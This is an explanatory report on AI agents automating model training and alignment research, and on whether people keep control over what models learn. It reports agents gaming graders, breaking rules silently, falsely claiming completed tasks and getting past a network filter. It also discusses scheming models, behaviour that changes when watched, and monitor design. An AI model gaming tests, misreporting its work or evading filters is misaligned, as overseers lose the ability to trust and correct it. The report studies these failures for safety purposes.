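The best result went from closing about 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones in March to closing about 72%. Some of that may be ordinary distillation. The rules don't forbid an agent to copy answers from a larger model that it runs itself. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 10 of its 28 runs, and they note that this fairly simple strategy can raise the score. The models are also all small, and agents train each one for a single test, so even a score of 51 wouldn't mean that an agent could produce a good general assistant.

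### Agents on an open research problem

Fine-tuning a small model is routine work for an engineer, but in April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents a problem without a known solution, the weak-to-strong problem posed by Burns and colleagues. They explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they chose it partly because success is measured by one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

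The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing results and code through a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, which took a total of 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

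Some of their methods were simple. One agent trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of examples, corrected its labels accordingly, and reached 0.78. The researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

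People still helped direct the search. Nine agents with no instructions about where to look soon settled on the same few approaches, mainly having the student train on its own predictions. The team improved faster and ended with a better result when the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. More detailed guidance hurt. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents given none, because the sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had tried the underlying idea in a smaller test. This seems to conflict with AutoTrainess, where detailed procedures helped. The findings may both be right, because the AutoTrainess procedures guard against mechanical errors in running a training job, while Wen and colleagues prescribed how to do research. Wen and colleagues' finding comes from development runs that they didn't repeat at full scale.

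The figure of 0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how good the methods are. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set also guided the search. The researchers therefore tested two of the ideas on new data, adjusting settings but not the method. The best idea also worked for judging mathematics and code. The second worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because two people spent a week adapting existing methods while nine agents searched for new ones around the clock.

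### Repairing safety failures

Other agents work on a model's behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as giving in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. It generates variations on the example, writes harmful and harmless versions of each, fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the data mixture and settings based on the results. The agent reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's sycophancy rate on a public test from 68% to 42%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. A Llama model lost other skills so easily during training that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them, and the failure rate fell by only about two percentage points.

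A3 chooses data and settings, but people set the training method. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) let agents choose the method too. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use data that they or any stronger model had generated, and a separate monitor had to approve their code before it ran. About three-quarters of the methods trained the target model on its own output.

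On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.43, the cube root of their product, but shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have a mean of zero, so a method scores zero if it makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

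The methods also did well on tests the agents couldn't see. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they did better in an automated audit, where another model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the failure. When agents worked toward a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so the variety of the tests matters a lot.

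The check for damage to other abilities was weaker. It rejected a method only if the drop was too large to be chance, which meant more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every drop was small enough to pass. Some of the safety improvement may therefore have come with a fair loss of usefulness.

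For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers. But the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine those methods.

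They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found similar results. They conclude that current agents may not need direction from experienced researchers. But every run began with a survey of published research, so the result shows only that agents could do without a person's suggestion for a particular run while still drawing on ideas that people had published. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed an approach from one earlier paper. When the researchers removed the survey in a single trial run, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

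### How often the agents cheated

An agent that trains models has the same incentive to cheat as any policy with a faulty grader, and it has more ways to do so because it can write and run code. Every group that looked for cheating found some, but the rates vary enormously.

In the original PostTrainBench study, Rank and colleagues found 23 violations among the agents they audited systematically. Opus 4.6 committed 12 of them in 84 runs. Agents often stated the rules correctly early on. In one case, an agent noted a restriction, failed for several hours to improve its model, and then broke the restriction without mentioning it again, possibly because the rule had dropped out of the text it could still see. The data give only weak support for Rank and colleagues' suggestion that more capable agents cheat more. Opus 4.6 performed best and had the most violations, but the second-best agent,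 Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none.

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods in their August study, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). About two-thirds of these were attempts to benefit from luck in the scoring. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues gave no rate in their April study, but said none of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat, and that the agents found new ways to cheat after the researchers repaired the environment.

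*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cheat on three data-prediction tasks. Each task contains a planted shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. In two of the tasks, an honest method also works, though less well. In the third, the labels are random, so an honest agent would report that there is nothing to learn. Two judge models classed 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as cheating. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi often recorded no experiments. Among the runs where it did, its rate was 46.8%.

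Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often. The records show that six of the seven agents each named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as cheating, so ignorance doesn't explain the cheating that remained.

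These percentages can't be averaged into one rate. Prasad and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt an agent, and they used small tables of numbers and no language models. Chen and colleagues used a monitor that rejected suspicious code before it ran. The comparison suggests that opportunity and supervision matter at least as much as the agent, and that an instruction alone is a poor safeguard.

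Hidden tests catch many false gains because shortcuts that work on the visible data often fail on new data. But these tests can miss some. In the April study, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on tests meant to be different, presumably because those tests had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend trying each idea on datasets from an entirely different source.

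### From experiments to released models

Most of these experiments use models that are tiny by laboratory standards, and it is uncertain how much of the work carries over to full-size ones. Anthropic has published two attempts, with quite different results.

Wen and colleagues tested the method that corrects the supervisor's labels on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method depends on the strong model making useful predictions before training, and on the production data those predictions were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the predictions was too crude, because it allowed only a single-letter answer.

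In the August study, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some training in good conduct, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures at the same time. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on the automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

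This is the closest published case to a model training its own successor, and the result is striking for so little data. But the agent was trying to improve its results on the same audit used to evaluate it, while full training also has to address everything the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that a released model goes through. They expect progress to slow for failures that appear only after days of independent work, because each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. The agents also have no score to improve for failures that nobody has written a test for yet.

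In every one of these studies, people chose the subject, such as sycophancy or function calling, built or selected the tests, and set the budget and the rules. RAND, an American research institute, reported in October 2026 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. Agents can already run a training experiment from start to finish, and can run hundreds for less than it costs to employ a researcher for a week, provided someone has first turned the goal into a score.

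## Do people lose control over what is learned?

Besides turning a goal into a score, training a model involves choosing the problems, writing the data, grading the attempts, picking the best training run and deciding when to stop. People can hand some of these decisions to machines and keep the others, so whether they lose control has to be judged separately for each one.

Control can also be direct or indirect. A person has direct control over what the policy learns from an attempt at 17 × 24 if she reads the attempt and marks it herself. Her control is indirect if she writes a program that compares every attempt with the correct answer, 408, because she sets the rule and a machine applies it.

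### Who makes each decision

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) finds that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda. It also finds that leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing goes to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements began as a model's idea. The November 2026 *Technical primer* of the AI Security Institute, a British government body, similarly reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

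| Decision | Who makes it now | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed exception | How much models influence the standards they help to draft, such as Claude's constitution |
| Choosing the problems | People and models | People wrote many of Olmo 3's prompts, while Absolute Zero and R-Zero write their own problems | The proportions for the strongest commercial models |
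| Writing the data | People for most pretraining text, often models for later examples | Olmo 3's published data, Anthropic's account of how it uses Claude | The training data of closed laboratories |
| Grading | Programs and models, with people for some of the hard cases | Constitutional AI, Olmo 3, Kimi K2 | How many human judgements companies buy, and how many of them are really a chatbot's |
| Selecting among runs | Agents within an experiment, people for released models | Agents picked each next method in the August study by Chen and colleagues | How often people overrule an agent's choice |
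| Stopping | A time limit or a plateau in agents' experiments, people for large runs | OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 | What would make a company stop, and who could insist on it |

Machines have taken over data and grading the most, and setting goals and stopping training the least. The evidence is uneven because much of what outsiders know about how goals are set and training is stopped comes from AI companies.

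Anthropic counts Claude as leading 26% of its model research, but the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Outside researchers disagree about how important this is. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the newspaper that the work is getting closer to full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people have for years used older models to write code for newer ones. In his view, earlier attempts to have models train new systems brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

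### Diluted judgement

Suppose developers train a judge model on 10,000 human labels, and the model then grades 10 million answers. People gave about 0.1% of all the labels, and their share shrinks if training continues.

But this percentage is a poor measure of control. If the raters had chosen the opposite answer in every pair, the judge would have reversed most of its 10 million verdicts. Each human label influences about 1,000 verdicts, so a person who labels carefully has more effect than she would if people did all the grading.

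Her mistakes also have more effect. If the raters tend to prefer confident answers, and the judge learns this and gets 5% of its 10 million verdicts wrong as a result, it makes the same error 500,000 times. If thousands of people had given those verdicts, some of their errors would have cancelled out.

People can regain some direct control by checking a random sample of the verdicts. If 5% are wrong, someone who checks 1,000 will usually estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether there are 10 million verdicts or 10 billion. But a fault that affects one verdict in 10,000 would spoil 1,000 verdicts out of 10 million, and a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time. Sampling also can't find errors that the checker would make herself.

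Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, calls generative models "label amplifiers" because they spread a small amount of human judgement over a large body of data. To find out whether faster computers could make that judgement unnecessary, Makrehchi imagines a trainer with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The trainer tries every possible labelling of the unlabelled examples, trains a model on each, and keeps the model that makes the fewest errors on the labelled ones. With two classes, 50 examples have 2⁵⁰ possible labellings, or about a quadrillion. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more examples in the same time.

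This limit matters little in practice, because nobody trains models by such a blind search and a pretrained model already makes good guesses. Makrehchi's other argument applies more widely. The system learns from labels what the trainer wants, and faster hardware can't supply that information. People therefore still have to state the objective, define the classes, provide the first examples and watch for drift, even if machines do nearly all the labelling.

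### Drift over generations

Small losses can add up when each model helps to train the next. If each generation keeps 99% of a good property, such as honesty about uncertainty, about 82% remains after 20 generations.

This calculation assumes that every change goes in the same direction and that nothing corrects it. If each generation moved up or down by one point at random, the typical change after 20 generations would be about 4.5 points instead of 18. Now suppose the changes all go in the same direction, but developers test each new model and use further training to restore a tenth of whatever it lacks compared with the original. The property then levels off at about 92%, or at about 99% if training restores half.

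For this to work, developers have to keep comparing new models with the original standard. If they compare each model only with the one before, the loss at each step is at most one point, which a test with a three-point margin of error would usually miss. The problem is worse if the previous model does the grading, because its standard may have shifted too.

Quintin Pope described this kind of drift when GPT-4 was new, in "Supervising AIs improving AIs", a research agenda he developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. In one example, a model cleans up its successor's training text by removing whatever it finds factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it removes more of the favourable texts about them, so the bias grows with each round, as flattery did in the earlier filtering example.

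Pope expects the same to happen with writing style and mildly held opinions. Outsiders could also start the process deliberately by getting a chatbot to express an opinion and then rating the answer highly, hoping the company trains on it. A subtler risk is that a model's words gradually stop meaning what people take them to mean. People control these systems mostly through language, so a model whose written reasoning no longer matches what it does would be harder to direct and check.

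Keeping some old data can help a model retain what it learned earlier. Pope cites work at Meta in which a model kept almost all of its initial performance on earlier tasks when the new training data included 1% of the old data. But if the model chooses which old examples to keep, its bias can affect that choice too.

Pope's group also wanted to detect changes that nobody had thought to test for. They proposed collecting many texts from the old and new models, sorting them automatically into groups by content, and having another model name each group. If 90% of the texts in a group called "positive statements about geese" come from the new model, training has probably made that model more favorable toward geese. This method would be useful alongside ordinary tests of the model. Checking only the training data isn't enough, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that shows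 no sign of it.

Experiments support the worry, but only over short periods. R-Zero's labels got worse over four rounds, and Meta's self-rewarding model gave answers that more than doubled in length over two rounds. Each round in both experiments continued from the previous model, without new human labels to correct it. Developers of commercial models often start a new generation by pretraining again on a large body of human text, which should remove some of the accumulated change. Neither experiment shows how much drift remains after that or comes close to 20 generations.

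### Raters who use AI

Developers who want to correct drift with fresh human labels need people to do the labeling themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in 404 Media that employers had dismissed several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models for using AI to do the work. One contractor told him that this happens "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands.

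According to an internal document that Cox obtained, some of these projects include more than 10,000 contractors. The people who review their work may not use AI either, even for translation or grammar. They also may not use programs that claim to detect AI writing, which the document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast, and they don't tell contractors which signs they noticed. Mercor, a company that employed two of Cox's sources, told him that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches.

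Cox spoke to four contractors and gives no overall rate, so his article shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. A count of dismissals wouldn't show that either, because it would leave out everyone who wasn't caught.

Raters who secretly take their labels from a chatbot do the most harm when developers use those labels to check a judge model. Suppose the judge agrees with 70% of genuine human labels and 95% of chatbot labels. If a fifth of the labels come from chatbots, the measured agreement is 75%. The judge appears more reliable than it is because the test partly compares it with a similar model.

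Cox's fourth source, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If careful raters choose the better answer 75% of the time, and 5% of the labels come from people who always choose the opposite of what a careful rater would, the share of labels favoring the better answer falls to 72.5%. One such person among thousands would hardly matter, as this contractor suspected. Many raters relying on the same chatbot are a greater danger because they all copy its mistakes.

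### The case for indirect control

Under the older methods, people had less control over what models learned than the amount of human labour suggests. In ordinary RLHF, the standard for a good response was implicit in tens of thousands of choices, made by people who disagreed with each other and usually gave no reasons. No one could read those choices and predict what a model would learn from them. People never had direct control over pretraining either, because no one can read trillions of tokens.

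A written principle is much easier to examine than a private collection of preference labels. Once it is published, as Anthropic's constitution has been, anyone can read it, object to it and propose another wording. A developer can also change it without collecting new labels, as Bai and colleagues did when their models scolded users. Developers can run the same test on every version of a model, while a group of human raters changes from month to month.

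Automated research can also leave a better record than human research. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before training began, including the objective, the data and the settings. They froze the paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards. One monitor approved the code, a second compared it with the paper, and any change to the code needed new approval. Few human research groups work under such strict rules. But the code monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same mistakes they did.

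People can read a principle to see what the developer wants, but they can't tell from it what the model learned, which may be something else. Defenders of indirect control therefore also have to show that people find out when training goes wrong and can stop it.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence that people do lose control over what is learned. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August post by Anthropic, reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

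On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-use training for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

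The companies lost time against their competitors during these pauses, so the pauses are real evidence that people can still stop training. However, OpenAI acted after its agents had done something people could see. People would get no such warning from a model that had learned to behave well only while watched. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

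### Judging whether the next model is safe

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, argues that people could keep the final decision and still approve a dangerous model. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps people judge whether the next one is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Its argument doesn't depend on the agents trying to deceive anyone.

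The plan includes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It is fairly easy to check whether the code for an experiment runs correctly, but much harder to decide what a good score on an honesty test implies about a more capable model in situations where no one can safely test it.

Agents that learn from human approval tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of these may be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than reviewers have time to read, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

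Even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion if all of it depends on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each test the same model for scheming. A safe model always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand and the tests are independent, ten passes reduce it to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that lets any model pass, ten passes reduce it only to about 9%. Such a shared error is more likely if copies of one model wrote all ten papers.

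Bowkis and colleagues support this mainly with reasoning. They also cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so the tests are only indirect evidence about errors that people would miss.

One reply is that science has always contained errors and has usually corrected them. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they point out that correction by trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Releasing a sufficiently capable scheming model might be a mistake that no one gets to correct. Whether it could be corrected depends on how much harm the first serious failure would do. So far, people have noticed the failures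 and changed the training, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

Their disagreement with people who defend automated alignment research is smaller than it might appear. Chen and colleagues cite the same argument as a reason to start with known failures, such as sycophancy, because existing tests can show whether a repair worked. They conclude that this kind of research may soon be practical to automate, with people still supplying the tests. In a later experiment, 12 of their agents worked for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model and reduced all ten failures together, so the approach isn't limited to tiny models.

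It is harder to say what happens if people stop choosing the tests. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage, in which people set the targets and assemble the evidence that a model is safe, and a later one, in which agents invent the measures and write most of the safety assessment. People would then act like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. If an agent's measure had a hidden flaw, all later research that tried to improve the score would inherit it. People would nominally keep indirect control, but machines would set the standards that other machines use to judge.

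Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to keep the evidence small enough for people to check. For example, agents could replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that another agent could predict the conclusions of the whole body from them. People would then examine only those studies. Researchers could test methods like this on questions that only experts can answer.

### Control of a model and influence over society

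*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society as AI takes on more of the work. Ordinary incentives would cause this, without any sudden jump in capability or openly hostile system. So even if a company had complete control over what its model learns, people in general could still lose influence, because every company and government would have a reason to hand over a little more to AI.

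*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The connection with training is also fairly loose, because a fall in the share of a chatbot's grades that come from people doesn't show that people are losing influence over markets or governments. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable, but they think preventing it would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation as well as research.

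### What governments ask of developers

On 30 November 2026, the AI Security Institute published a letter to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it warned of a problem that begins well before full automation: if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other models, and errors those models miss can affect later generations of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what the models can do.

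The institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also called its conclusions highly uncertain. Shortages of computing power and data could slow progress, and many of the institute's figures come from the developers' own assessments.

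The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street asks developers to share what they know about the risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. People should also be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on these principles in 2027, but US President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

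Some proposals in the United States focus on preparation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to give the government and the public a better view of automated AI research, and to define in advance when it would pose a severe risk. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work on safety or on spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that slowing development would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would do little harm if the danger never appeared. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay that also favours targeted policy, gives another reason for disclosure. It argues that most of the change will happen out of public view, and that the public may not notice it because AI already improves faster than most people can follow.

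Existing rules cover parts of this. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counts 12 companies with published safety policies. Such policies set capability thresholds, which can include the ability to automate AI research. The review also discusses California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the European Union's Code of Practice, which gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Neither the law nor the code specifies how much of a model's data or grading has to come from people.

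Outside testing also depends partly on the companies' consent. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the AI Security Institute gets access to new models before release under voluntary agreements. A month earlier, the institute had disclosed that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.
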